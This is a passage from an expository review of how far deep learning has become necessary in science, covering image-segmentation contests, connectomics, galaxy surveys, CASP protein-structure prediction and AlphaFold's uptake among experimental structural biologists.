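The last two rows show the same type of network, but their scores on kidney tumours differ by 28 points. A laboratory that adopts deep learning may gain little if it configures the network badly. Likewise, outperforming a threshold that nobody tuned is weak evidence in a neural network's favour.

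Recent contests have followed the same pattern. *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* (2026) reports that a combination of three nnU-Nets, trained partly on artificial tumours, won the 2025 edition of BraTS, a long-running competition on brain tumours. The paper's own entry came second without artificial tumours and with a single model for each case. *The MYOSAIQ Challenge* (2026) found that every team in a contest on scarred heart muscle had used a network inspired by the U-Net.

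*TriALS* (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026), the most informative of these contests, also measured how well people do. Teams had to outline liver lesions in CT scans from Egypt and China, and 12 of the 14 entries from the 2024 and 2025 editions were built on nnU-Net. On scans taken after an injection of contrast dye, which makes lesions stand out, the best program averaged a Dice score of 0.754 across three hospitals. Two radiologists who outlined the same 16 cases agreed with each other at 0.742. With so few cases, the plausible range for the radiologists' score is 0.54 to 0.93, so the program was roughly as good as a radiologist but not demonstrably better.

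Many hospitals in Africa and Asia lack contrast dye, and without it the best program's average score fell to 0.57. It almost never found lesions smaller than 100 cubic millimetres, or about 6 mm across. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the leading team increased its preliminary training from 30 public datasets to 86, but its score on lesions visible without dye barely changed (0.553 and 0.552). Some information may be missing from the images, and no method of analysis can restore it.

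All the leading entries in these recent contests used deep learning, though older techniques survive as components. The closest to an exception was a finalist in a 2024 contest on mycetoma, a disfiguring tropical infection. That finalist combined a learning system with hand-designed measurements of shape, according to *AI for Mycetoma Diagnosis in Histopathological Images* (2025). Winners in the 2021 contests also recommended adding other methods to a group of neural networks.

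The contests are good evidence for a performance requirement in difficult segmentation, but they cannot show how far behind a carefully built program without deep learning would finish, because hardly anyone enters one any more. Habit may be part of the reason, since nearly half of the lead developers in the 2021 survey had trained in computer science and only 22% of teams included an expert on the medical or biological problem. But entry was open, and a team that could win with a simple method that needed few resources would have had good reason to try. Contest scores are also a poor guide to performance in other hospitals, where a model may fail because it has learned cues peculiar to the training images.

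### One model for many kinds of image

A U-Net trained on liver scans is no use for counting yeast. Until recently, each new task needed its own outlines and training, so small laboratories had good reason to keep using thresholds. General segmentation models are meant to remove the need for this repeated work.

Many image-analysis tools build on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on 11 million everyday photographs with a billion outlined objects. SAM outlines an object when a user clicks on it. Cellpose-SAM, a version for microscopy, needs no clicks. *Bridging Foundation Models and ASTM Metallurgical Standards for Automated Grain Size Estimation* (2026) explains that Cellpose-SAM keeps the part of SAM that extracts image features and adds a layer that predicts three numbers for every pixel: the probability that it belongs to a cell, and the vertical and horizontal components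 of an arrow pointing towards the cell's centre. The program then follows the arrows and groups pixels that arrive at the same centre into one cell, so it can separate cells that touch. The paper applies this tool to the grains in metal.

*Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation* (Archit and Pape, 2026) compared foundation models on 36 microscopy datasets of four kinds. Cellpose-SAM, which was trained on 3.34 million outlined cells and nuclei, ranked among the top three for every kind of image, as did Archit and Pape's own method. SAM3, a newer general model that takes written instructions, did worse than the specialised models, so knowledge of everyday pictures evidently does not yet replace training on microscope images. SAM3's results also depended on the wording of the instruction. On one set of fluorescent nuclei, it found nothing when asked for a "nucleus", scored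 0.37 for "cell" and reached 0.51 for "bright spots".

Results are similar for medical scans. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 2.1 million three-dimensional scans without outlines. The models learned by filling in hidden parts of the scans. After further training on each task, the better one beat nnU-Net by an average of 1.9 Dice points across 34 segmentation datasets. None of the other general models in the comparison beat nnU-Net, even though nnU-Net is trained from scratch on every dataset. Several of nnU-Net's developers also worked on the new models, and independent contests will be a better test of the advantage.

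An improvement of 1.9 points is unlikely to change the conclusion of most studies. The change in convenience is more important. If a free model outlines cells adequately on the first attempt, a biologist no longer has to draw training examples or configure a network, and deep learning, which once took more effort than simpler tools, begins to take less.

### Tracing the wiring of a fly's brain

Researchers use machine learning for accuracy, but also because some image collections are too large to analyse without it. The clearest case is connectomics, which maps every neuron in a piece of brain and the synapses through which neurons communicate.

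The brain of an adult fruit fly measures about 750 by 350 by 250 micrometres, smaller than a poppy seed. To photograph it in enough detail to see synapses, a team sliced it very thinly and took 21 million electron-microscope images, according to *Mapping an Entire (Fly) Brain*, a Princeton University article republished by the Association of American Universities. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes how the FlyWire project turned the images into a wiring diagram. Software aligned the images, and a neural network grouped the pixels into pieces of neuron. A separate program detected the synapses. People then checked the neurons in three dimensions, joining pieces that the software had wrongly separated and splitting those it had wrongly merged.

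The finished diagram contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. The neurons' branches have a combined length of about 149 metres. Proofreading took around 33 person-years and was shared among research groups, paid teams and volunteers, some of whom had come from an online game about tracing neurons.

How long would the work have taken by hand? Two leading members of the project have given very different answers. Sebastian Seung of Princeton put it at almost 50,000 person-years, while Gregory Jefferis of Cambridge told Fortune (2023) that it would have been roughly 2,000. Dividing 149 metres by each estimate gives the speed that it implies, for a working year of 2,000 hours:

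| Time to trace 149 metres | Implied speed per hour |
|---|---|
| 50,000 person-years | 1.5 micrometres |
| 2,000 person-years | 37 micrometres |
| 33 person-years | 2,260 micrometres |

Seung and Jefferis may have had different tasks in mind, since colouring in a neuron's whole cross-section on every slice takes far longer than clicking along its centre. But even by the lower estimate, tracers would have to work about 60 times faster to match FlyWire's proofreading time. They would also have to mark 54.5 million synapses, which at ten seconds each would take another 76 person-years, more than twice the whole proofreading effort.

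A team of 100 people could in principle finish 2,000 person-years of work in two decades, but it is hard to imagine a funder paying for it. Mapping only a sample of neurons could show how long a typical neuron is, but researchers need every neuron along the path to follow a signal from the eye to the neurons that control movement. Much smaller nervous systems can be mapped by hand, as biologists did in the 1980s for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

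The automated map still depends on human proofreading. When Dorkenwald and colleagues rechecked 826 finished neurons, the earlier versions scored 99.2% by volume on the F1 measure. The finest twigs are less complete. The team had attached almost 94% of the detected sending sides of synapses to a proofread neuron, but only about 45% of the receiving sides. They advise users to set a minimum number of synapses before treating two neurons as connected, and used a minimum of five in their own analysis.

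Human checking has become the main limit on larger maps. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, software divided up the entire volume, but people proofread only some of the neurons. Researchers have responded with more machine learning. *Autoproof* (2025) trained a model on past corrections to a map of a male fruit fly's nervous system and estimates that it could deliver 90% of the value of one kind of proofreading at a fifth of the cost. The system also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years. This raised the map's completeness by only 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that much small-scale repair remains.

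### Sorting a billion galaxies

Astronomers face a similar problem but divide the work differently. Euclid, a European Space Agency telescope launched in 2023, is surveying about a third of the sky and should photograph some 1.5 billion galaxies in six years. The first survey data, released in March 2025, covered less than half a percent of the planned area and contained 26 million galaxies.

Most galaxies in Euclid's images are too small or faint to show much structure. To describe the clearer ones, the Euclid team trained a deep-learning model called Zoobot on volunteers' answers. Nearly 10,000 people on the Galaxy Zoo website spent a month answering questions about Euclid pictures, such as whether a galaxy had spiral arms. Zoobot then described 380,000 galaxies. The European Space Agency expects about 250 times as many galaxies of similar clarity by the end of the survey, or some 95 million.

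Whether volunteers could classify the galaxies without the model depends on how many people must look at each one. The original Galaxy Zoo, which opened in 2007, drew about 100,000 people, who made some 40 million classifications of nearly 900,000 galaxies, or about 45 each. At that rate, 95 million galaxies would require 4.3 billion classifications, more than a hundred times the original total. With one classification per galaxy, the total would be only about two and a half times the original, but a single volunteer's mistake would be enough to misclassify a galaxy. Astronomers who only want the overall proportion of spirals could have volunteers classify just a random sample.

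Sampling does not help with finding rare objects. The Euclid team also searched the first data for strong gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or rings. It found 497 candidates, or about one for every 50,000 galaxies detected, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Deep-learning models made the first selection, so people did not have to look at millions of ordinary galaxies. Volunteers then inspected the most promising pictures, and expert astronomers graded what was left.

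### Where older tools are enough

Finding galaxies is easier than describing them. Since the 1990s astronomers have relied on SExtractor, a program that estimates the brightness of the background sky, marks groups of connected pixels above a threshold and raises the threshold to separate objects that overlap. The detection step uses no machine learning and can handle millions of objects. The size of a collection therefore does not make machine learning necessary by itself. The need depends on whether a simple rule can do the job, because a computer can easily apply such a rule to a very large number of objects.

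In microscopy, too, a threshold followed by a watershed usually finds nuclei that are bright and well separated, and when it makes a mistake, anyone can see why. Newer tools also use watershed. µSAM, one of the models in Archit and Pape's comparison, uses a neural network to predict where cells and their boundaries lie, then separates the cells with a watershed.

Small collections may need no automation. A person who takes 20 seconds to outline a cell can finish 300 cells in 100 minutes. Training a U-Net from scratch on such a set makes little sense, because the laboratory would have to outline many of the cells by hand as training examples. Ready-made models weaken this argument because they need no new examples, but someone still has to check their output against a few hand-drawn outlines.

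Contest entries are a poor guide to what ordinary laboratories use. In the full-text count of *PLOS ONE* articles, only 7.1% of those in the life sciences reported an AI method, compared with 94% of the contest teams surveyed in 2021. Many of those articles contain no images, and the early ones predate the U-Net, so the figure does not measure the share of microscopy laboratories that use deep learning today, but it suggests that much of biology has been published without it. Microscopists do not regard outlining as a solved problem. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Open Bioimage Analysis and two partner organisations, they asked for better segmentation tools, clearer documentation and easier-to-use software.

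## Can anyone predict protein structures competitively without deep learning?

Apparently no one can predict the structures of single proteins competitively without deep learning. Since 2020 the best predictions of a protein's three-dimensional shape have come from deep learning, and the leading teams now build on some version of AlphaFold. The clearest exception is RNA, where human experts still beat the deep-learning programs in 2022. By 2024 the experts who did best on RNA, and the physicists who did best on antibodies, were using AlphaFold too.

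### The prediction problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, which come in 20 common kinds. A typical chain has a few hundred residues and folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the sequence of residues from a gene, but working out the shape by experiment is slow. Structure prediction means calculating the shape from the sequence.

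Before deep learning, researchers had two main approaches. They could copy the shape of a template, a related protein whose structure was already known, or they could simulate the forces between atoms and search for the fold with the lowest energy. The first approach fails when no related protein has a known structure. The second has to search an enormous number of possible shapes using approximate formulas.

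The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has compared methods every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that they have not yet made public. The organisers release the sequences, teams submit predictions made by any method, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental structures. This is close to an ideal test for a performance requirement. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that 110 research groups from 22 countries submitted over 128,000 predictions to CASP16 in 2024.

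### Scoring a predicted structure

CASP's best-known score for single proteins is GDT_TS:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as it can. P1 is the percentage of residues that then lie within 1 ångström of their true position, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart.

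Suppose a prediction for a 200-residue protein places 90 residues within 1 ångström of their experimental positions, 140 within 2, 176 within 4 and 194 within 8. The percentages are 45, 70, 88 and 97, and the score is their average, 75. Researchers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable with an experimental result.

A single mistake can lower the score sharply. If a prediction has both halves of a protein exactly right but the angle between them wrong, the overlay fits only one half and the score drops to around 50. Assessors therefore split some proteins into smaller evaluation units, often single domains, which are compact parts that fold on their own.

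### Why related sequences reveal which residues touch

Related proteins in different species usually keep the same shape even as their sequences diverge. Researchers line up these sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain.

Suppose residue 30 has a positive charge and touches residue 75, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes residue 30 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may become unstable. A second mutation that makes residue 75 positive restores the attraction, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. Now suppose position 30 is positive in half of the sequences and position 75 is negative in half. If the positions were unrelated, about 25% of sequences would have both charges. If 45% do, that suggests the residues touch, even though they are 45 places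 apart in the chain.

Two residues can vary together without touching. If residue 30 touches 75, and 75 touches 110, then 30 and 110 will also vary together. Statistical methods that consider all the columns of a sequence alignment at once can separate most direct links from indirect ones, but they need many varied sequences. Researchers were already using these methods to predict structures before AlphaFold.

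### How AlphaFold2 works

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered AlphaFold2 in CASP14 in 2020. It had trained the network mainly on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. A prediction takes six steps.

1. The program searches databases for related sequences and aligns them. It also looks for templates, though it can often manage without any.
2. It sets up two tables of numbers. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues, which comes to encode how the two lie relative to each other. A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 such entries.
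3. The two tables exchange information through 48 successive blocks of the network. Columns that vary together change the entry for that pair of residues, and the pair entries in turn influence how the network compares residues within each sequence. Each block also compares pairs in threes. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart.
4. The structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid triangle, starts with all the triangles at the same point, and moves and rotates them over eight rounds. It also works out the angles of the side chains, the parts of the residues that stick out from the backbone.
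5. The program feeds its results back in at the start and repeats the calculation, normally three times. This is called recycling, and it lets the network correct an early draft.
6. Finally, the network estimates its own accuracy at each residue, as a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. This is a forecast of how well the distances from that residue to its neighbours will match an experiment. Users generally trust regions above 90 and disregard the shape of regions below 50, many of which have no fixed shape in reality.

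None of the six steps simulates the forces between atoms. AlphaFold3, which DeepMind released as a web server in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules.

The confidence scores have performed well. In one CASP16 exercise, teams had to find the most accurate structures among about 8,000 AlphaFold models of each protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that structures chosen by AlphaFold2's own scores were a median of about 0.02 below the best available in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the best independent methods, the gap was about 0.05.

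### From 40 to 90

The older approaches did worst on proteins without a usable template. The best team's median GDT_TS on these proteins was about 40 or lower in every contest up to 2016. The first AlphaFold came close to 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached 87 in 2020. The median for the best prediction across all single proteins in 2020, including the easier ones, was above 90.

The proteins differ from one contest to the next, so small changes in these figures mean little, but a rise from 40 to 87 is far too large to be explained by the choice of proteins. Better data cannot account for it either, because although databases of sequences and structures grew over those years, AlphaFold2's rivals in 2020 could use the same public data and finished far behind. Some of those rivals also used deep learning, so the gap in 2020 reflects the design of AlphaFold2's network as well as the use of deep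 learning.

### RNA: experts ahead, but not by much

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block. It carries genetic messages, but many RNA molecules also fold up and do work in the cell. CASP added RNA in 2022, and human experts outperformed the deep-learning programs in that first round, according to *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025). Four of the targets were artificial nanostructures, and some experts could guess the intended design from the sequence.

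In 2024 the three best groups on RNA and DNA again relied on human experts, and 12 groups beat the AlphaFold3 server on single molecules. But these groups also used deep learning. The winner, Vfold, combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold3. KiharaLab, another of the three, built its RNA predictions around its own deep-learning program, NuFold (Kagaya, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025, *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16*). AlphaFold3 was also at a disadvantage because it does not search for RNA or DNA templates.

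Predictions depended heavily on templates. At least one group found roughly the right fold for 21 of the 36 single molecules, and 19 of those 21 had a template. Kretsch and colleagues measured accuracy by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. When two laboratories determine the same RNA structure in good detail, their results typically agree at 0.8 or better. Excluding molecules with a very close template, predictions passed 0.8 for only three targets, all with a fairly similar known structure. The experts won the contest, but nearly everyone did badly on molecules without a similar known structure.

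The main reason is probably a shortage of training examples. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Related sequences seem to help. CASP16 included several RNAs from one family with no known structure, and an automated search found 551 related sequences for one of them but only 43 for another. The best TM-score was 0.376 for the first and 0.284 for the second, both poor.

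### Antibodies: a physics-based method finds the right place

An antibody is a protein that the immune system makes to bind a foreign molecule, its antigen. Predicting how the two fit together is hard because related sequences contain almost no clues about which residues touch. An animal can develop a new antibody within weeks, so the antibody and antigen have no long history of evolving together.

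In 2022 the best group on these targets ran AlphaFold, a deep learning program, many times with different random starting points and settings, then chose among the results. Two years later a group called kozakovvajda did better by returning to docking, an older technique. Its ClusPro program tries a huge number of positions and orientations of one protein around the other and scores each with approximate physical formulas. *Modeling Protein–Protein and Protein–Ligand Interactions by the ClusPro Team in CASP16* describes how the group combined these arrangements with others from AlphaFold, then used AlphaFold to refine them.

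*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the kozakovvajda group succeeded on over 60% of the eight antibody and nanobody targets. A nanobody is a small antibody fragment derived from llamas and their relatives. The group clearly beat AlphaFold3, even when other teams ran AlphaFold3 many times. One target was a nanobody attached to human haemoglobin. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that most groups predicted each molecule's structure correctly, but only kozakovvajda correctly predicted how the two fit together. The next six models had the nanobody in about the right place but facing the wrong way.

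This is the best evidence from CASP16 that physics can add something AlphaFold lacks, but it is weak. Five successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 25% and 90%. Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of the success came from docking and how much from the extensive AlphaFold sampling used with it. The advantage did not carry over to small, drug-like molecules, where AlphaFold3 beat every competing group, including kozakovvajda, and a widely used conventional docking program did worse.

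### Large assemblies

Many proteins work in groups called complexes, and AlphaFold also transformed the prediction of their structures. The share of complexes for which at least one team produced a successful model rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022, after DeepMind had released a version trained on complexes. The standard for success is lenient, however, and in 2024 even the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy.

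The table shows some of the 2024 targets. DockQ rates how well the contact surfaces between chains in a model match those in the experimental structure, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 indicates a reasonable model. The last column gives the score that only about one model in 20 exceeded.

| Complex | Chains | DockQ |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a viral protein | 2 | 0.95 |
| Antibody on a viral protein | 6 | 0.91 |
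| Viral assembly of six kinds of protein | 12 | 0.73 |
| Human assembly of two kinds of protein | 27 | 0.33 |
| Three copies of a viral protein | 3 | 0.32 |
| Nanobody on human haemoglobin | 6 | 0.20 |

A complex of three chains was as hard to predict as one of 27, so size is not the only difficulty. But very large complexes strain the teams' computers. One bacterial assembly has 24 chains, more than most groups could handle, so the organisers asked for only eight.

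No physics-based group led on large assemblies, but expert knowledge helped with some of them. AlphaFold tended to bend a long fibre from the tail of a virus that infects bacteria, although biologists know that such fibres are usually straight. The MULTICOM team used AlphaFold to predict the fibre in three overlapping pieces, which all came out straight, and then joined them.

### When every team starts from AlphaFold

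*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model had the right fold in all 74 evaluation units, so the 2024 teams had little left to compete over on single proteins. Most of the 69 groups that described their methods used AlphaFold2, and nearly half used AlphaFold3. Groups that used neither did worse.

That last comparison does not show how a good team without any deep learning would have fared, because groups without AlphaFold may have had less money or experience, and some may have used other deep-learning programs. General-purpose AI agents may be an alternative to specialised programs. Zheng (2026) reports in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that coding agents predict structures reasonably well if they can search sequence and structure databases, and much worse if they can't. But these agents run on large language models, so they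 still depend on deep learning.

Performance differences between teams that shared the same base model came mostly from how they used it. The winning laboratory, led by Jianyi Yang, cut floppy stretches out of the sequences and often modelled a protein in fragments. Other successful groups searched more databases for related sequences or generated many more candidate structures. Extra computing could even make up for an older model. Elofsson (2025) found in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that AlphaFold3's small advantage over AlphaFold2 on complexes disappeared when teams ran AlphaFold2 on a massive scale. Few groups were good at choosing among their own candidates. Each could submit five models per target, and many leading groups ranked their best one first only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance.

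The AlphaFold3 server, used with little human help, shows how much these refinements helped. In the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *TS Analysis*, a ranking of 110 groups by GDT_TS, it came 23rd under one formula and 13th under another that penalises bad predictions more heavily. Under the second formula, it scored 0.28 standard deviations above the average per target, compared with 0.49 for Yang's best entry. Yuan and colleagues ranked the groups on a broader set of measures, counting only the model each group had ranked first. The server came second, with no statistically significant difference from the winner.

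A team in this part of the contest now has little chance of leading without AlphaFold, though no rule requires it. Using it gives a team no advantage over the many others that also use it. Progress has also slowed. When Yuan and colleagues matched the 2022 and 2024 targets for difficulty, the average best score on a stricter version of GDT_TS was 80.8 in 2022 and 81.0 in 2024. Many predictions now match the experimental structures about as closely as the precision of the experiments allows, so there is little room for any team to pull ahead.

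The organisers have responded by moving the contest towards unsolved problems. For CASP17, held in 2026, the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) lists antibody complexes as a separate category and limits protein targets largely to difficult ones. Entrants have moved too, and partway through the contest more groups had submitted models of RNA (103) than of single proteins (99), according to the Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026).

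The first CASP17 results came out at a meeting in Rome in late November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects among their candidates, so it competes largely on how well it combines and chooses predictions, which is also what separated teams in 2024. The report relies on the supercomputer centre's own account and covers only the categories in which its team did well, so it does not show whether physics-based groups led on RNA in 2026, or how close they came on antibodies.

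## Do experimental structural biologists need AlphaFold?

Experimental structural biologists can do most of their work without AlphaFold, but many now use it. They measure the structures that CASP's entrants try to predict. About one in five of the structures they deposited in 2024 came from a paper that cites AlphaFold2. Biologists who study proteins unlike any already solved rely on it far more. The number of experiments has not fallen. Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold leads biologists towards unfamiliar proteins or back to familiar ones.

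### Where a prediction enters an experiment

A team that wants to determine a protein's structure must first get cells to produce the protein and then purify it. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, estimate that a structure costs roughly $100,000 to $300,000 and takes months to years. Most attempts fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, obtained structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected. AlphaFold can help a team decide which part of a protein to produce, but the team still has to make and purify that part.

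The most common method is X-ray crystallography. It accounts for about three-quarters of the 61,638 structures from 2017 to early 2024 that Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, analysed. The team grows a crystal, in which copies of the protein repeat in a regular pattern, and fires X-rays at it. Electrons in the crystal scatter the X-rays into a pattern of spots. Each spot corresponds to one wave in the crystal's electron density, and adding up the waves gives a map of where the atoms are:

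ρ(x) = (1/V) Σ F(h) cos(2πh·x − α(h))

Here ρ(x) is the electron density at point x, V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and h labels the spots. F(h) is the strength of a wave and α(h) is its phase, which fixes where its crests lie. The brightness of a spot gives the strength, but the detector cannot record the phase. Crystallographers call this the phase problem.

The missing phases matter a great deal. For example, two waves of equal strength, one with half the wavelength of the other, add up to a single tall peak at a point where their crests meet. If the shorter wave shifts by half its own wavelength, the sum has two lower peaks, one on each side of that point. The detector would record the same brightness for both arrangements.

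Almost 90% of the X-ray structures in the sample got around the problem by molecular replacement, which borrows phases from a similar structure:

1. The crystallographer chooses a known structure as a starting model.
2. Software rotates and shifts the model inside the repeating unit until the spots it would produce best match the measured ones.
3. The software calculates phases from the placed model and combines them with the measured strengths to make a first map.
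4. The crystallographer corrects the model where it disagrees with the map, recalculates the phases and repeats the process.

As a rule of thumb, the starting model should share at least 30% of its amino-acid sequence with the target. Before 2021, a crystallographer without such a model often had to obtain phases through extra experiments, for example by adding heavy atoms to the crystal. An AlphaFold prediction can now serve as the starting model.

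Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) does not require crystals. Researchers freeze many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and photograph them with an electron microscope. Each picture shows one molecule from an unknown angle, and software combines hundreds of thousands of them into a three-dimensional density map. There is no phase problem, but the map is often too blurred to show individual atoms, so biologists fit known structures of the component proteins into it. Edich, Briggs and colleagues (2022) describe how AlphaFold2 helps with this step, especially when nobody has solved the structure of one of the components.

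### How many use it

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) links 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank to 87,656 papers and treats a citation of a key AlphaFold paper as a sign of use. Papers citing AlphaFold2 accounted for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. The share was 38.7% for cryo-EM and 20.2% for X-ray crystallography.

These three figures cannot all be shares of the same total. About a fifth of the structures in Hill and Stein's sample came from cryo-EM, so the combined share would be at least 23%. The overall figure may include structures that have no published paper and so no citations.

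AlphaFold use grew quickly, then levelled off. A logistic curve fitted to only the first 18 months of data predicted the later plateau. Early growth usually gives little information about where use will level off, but AlphaFold spread so fast that its steepest growth may have been over by late 2022. Predicting the plateau was also easier in hindsight than it would have been in 2022.

Citations probably undercount the use of AlphaFold. The hosts of the AlphaFold database ask users to cite three papers, but by 2024 only about 2% of papers on proteins cited any of them. Hill and Stein suspect that many users don't cite the papers. More may omit the citation as AlphaFold becomes routine.

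Some papers cite AlphaFold without using it. In *AI in Science*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) link 550,000 publications to AlphaFold2, directly or through a chain of citations. They estimate that 218,000 articles use elements of it in their methods.

The Protein Data Bank holds a more direct record, because crystallographers who use molecular replacement can state where their starting model came from, and about 90% do. After DeepMind released the first predictions in July 2021, about 9% of these structures had an AlphaFold starting model. This figure excludes other uses, such as planning which part of a protein to produce. It also excludes some indirect dependence, since a structure solved with AlphaFold's help can become an ordinary starting model for the next protein.

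### A starting point for unfamiliar proteins

To find out who benefits, Hill and Stein compared each protein's sequence with those of all the proteins solved before it. The use of molecular replacement increased for every kind of protein after July 2021, but it increased most for those with no similar solved structure.

| Sequence shared with the closest solved protein | Use of molecular replacement before July 2021 | Change afterwards |
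|---|---|---|
| No detectable similarity | Just under 50% | +21 points |
| Up to 33% | Over 70% | +12 points |
| More than 33% | About 90% or more | +5 to +7 points |

AlphaFold is the most likely cause of the 21-point rise. Proteins with a usable relative had long been about 40 percentage points more likely to be solved by molecular replacement than those without one. This gap began to close only after the release and had fallen below 10 points by early 2024. By then, among structures solved by molecular replacement with a stated starting model, more than half of those without a usable relative had an AlphaFold starting model, compared with about 10% of the others. A general trend may still explain part of the rise, because molecular replacement also became slightly more common for proteins with close relatives.

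The biologists who gain most from AlphaFold are a minority, since 87% of the structures in the sample had a usable relative. Crystallographers also solved structures without a usable relative before 2021, so for many of them AlphaFold replaces a slower method. Some have used it to determine structures they had previously failed to solve, and for those proteins it came close to being a requirement.

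AlphaFold does not seem to make the finished structures more accurate. Sun and colleagues compared structures from papers citing AlphaFold with other structures by R-free, a measure of how badly a model disagrees with a small part of the diffraction data that the crystallographer set aside while building it. The AlphaFold group had worse scores but also poorer diffraction data, and the difference disappeared among structures with equally good data. Biologists apparently turn to AlphaFold for harder cases. The comparison does not cover proteins that nobody could have solved without AlphaFold, but for the rest there is no sign that researchers need it to match the accuracy of their peers.

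### Why the experiments continue

Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, there was no decline in deposits of experimental structures or in the number of papers reporting them in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. A decline in deposits would be expected if predictions could replace experiments. More than 60% of the last structures in the sample relied on data collected after the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects. The average confidence score for the proteins they solved fell by only about one point on the 100-point scale, which shows that they did not move in large numbers to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

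AlphaFold's predictions contain errors, even where its confidence scores are high. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared about 100 predictions with experimental results. In the regions that AlphaFold marked as very reliable, the typical position was off by 0.6 ångströms, and about 10% of positions were off by more than 2 ångströms. Both figures are about twice those for two crystal structures of the same protein. Such errors rarely change the overall fold, but they can matter to a chemist designing a drug to fit a small pocket. According to Berkeley Lab, whose scientists took part, the team concluded that predictions are best treated as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

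A prediction may also not show the shape a biologist needs, because many proteins change shape as they work and AlphaFold2 usually gives only one. The biologist may want to see the protein bound to a drug molecule or embedded in a membrane, and an experiment can reproduce those conditions. Edich and colleagues also note that AlphaFold2 leaves out the helper molecules and chemical modifications that many proteins need. AlphaFold3 can include many of these, so some of the limits found in 2022 no longer apply.

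A survey of structural biologists supports the same conclusion. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a critical essay by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, from a branch of the American Association of University Professors, quotes the survey from a later revision of Hill and Stein's paper. Asked whether they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation, about 29% of respondents said they never did, 42% said they usually did not, and only 6% said they did always or most of the time. The essay does not give the number of respondents. It treats the answers as evidence that few biologists trust AlphaFold's results, but the question was about skipping experiments, so a crystallographer who starts every project from an AlphaFold model could still answer "never".

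Habit and career incentives may also keep experiments going. Hill and Stein point out that structural biologists have trained for years in experimental methods and may keep using them after the results stop being useful. They regard continued publication in leading journals as evidence against this, but that evidence is fairly weak because the reviewers of such papers often have the same training.

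### What other biologists do with the predictions

Most people who use protein structures never determine one. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had found a protein called Bouncer on the surface of zebrafish eggs and shown that fertilisation depends on it, but her team did not know how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for another protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that three sperm proteins join to bind Bouncer. Further experiments supported the idea, which the team published in *Cell* in 2024. Nobody had solved the structure of Tmem81, so without a prediction the team might have had to wait until someone did.

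To see whether this happens often, Hill and Stein used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in two groups. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so the predictions added little to what biologists knew about them. For the other 92%, a prediction was often the first structural information available. Leaving out papers that report structures, publications on these unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to publications on the solved ones. By 2024 the difference was 35 to 40%. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, the overall effect is 23 to 32% in the later revision.

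These are relative increases. In the database behind the estimate, the yearly number of papers fell for both groups after 2021, by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones. Curators add papers by hand and probably had not finished adding those from recent years. If they added papers on little-known proteins sooner, that alone could produce part of the effect.

Too few papers also cited AlphaFold to account for most of the effect. Papers on previously unsolved proteins cited it about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, which suggests that it played a part, but only about 2% of all papers cited it. Even a 16% increase means that roughly one in seven papers on unsolved proteins is extra, so most of the extra papers do not cite AlphaFold. Either citations miss most of its influence or something else also drew biologists to these proteins.

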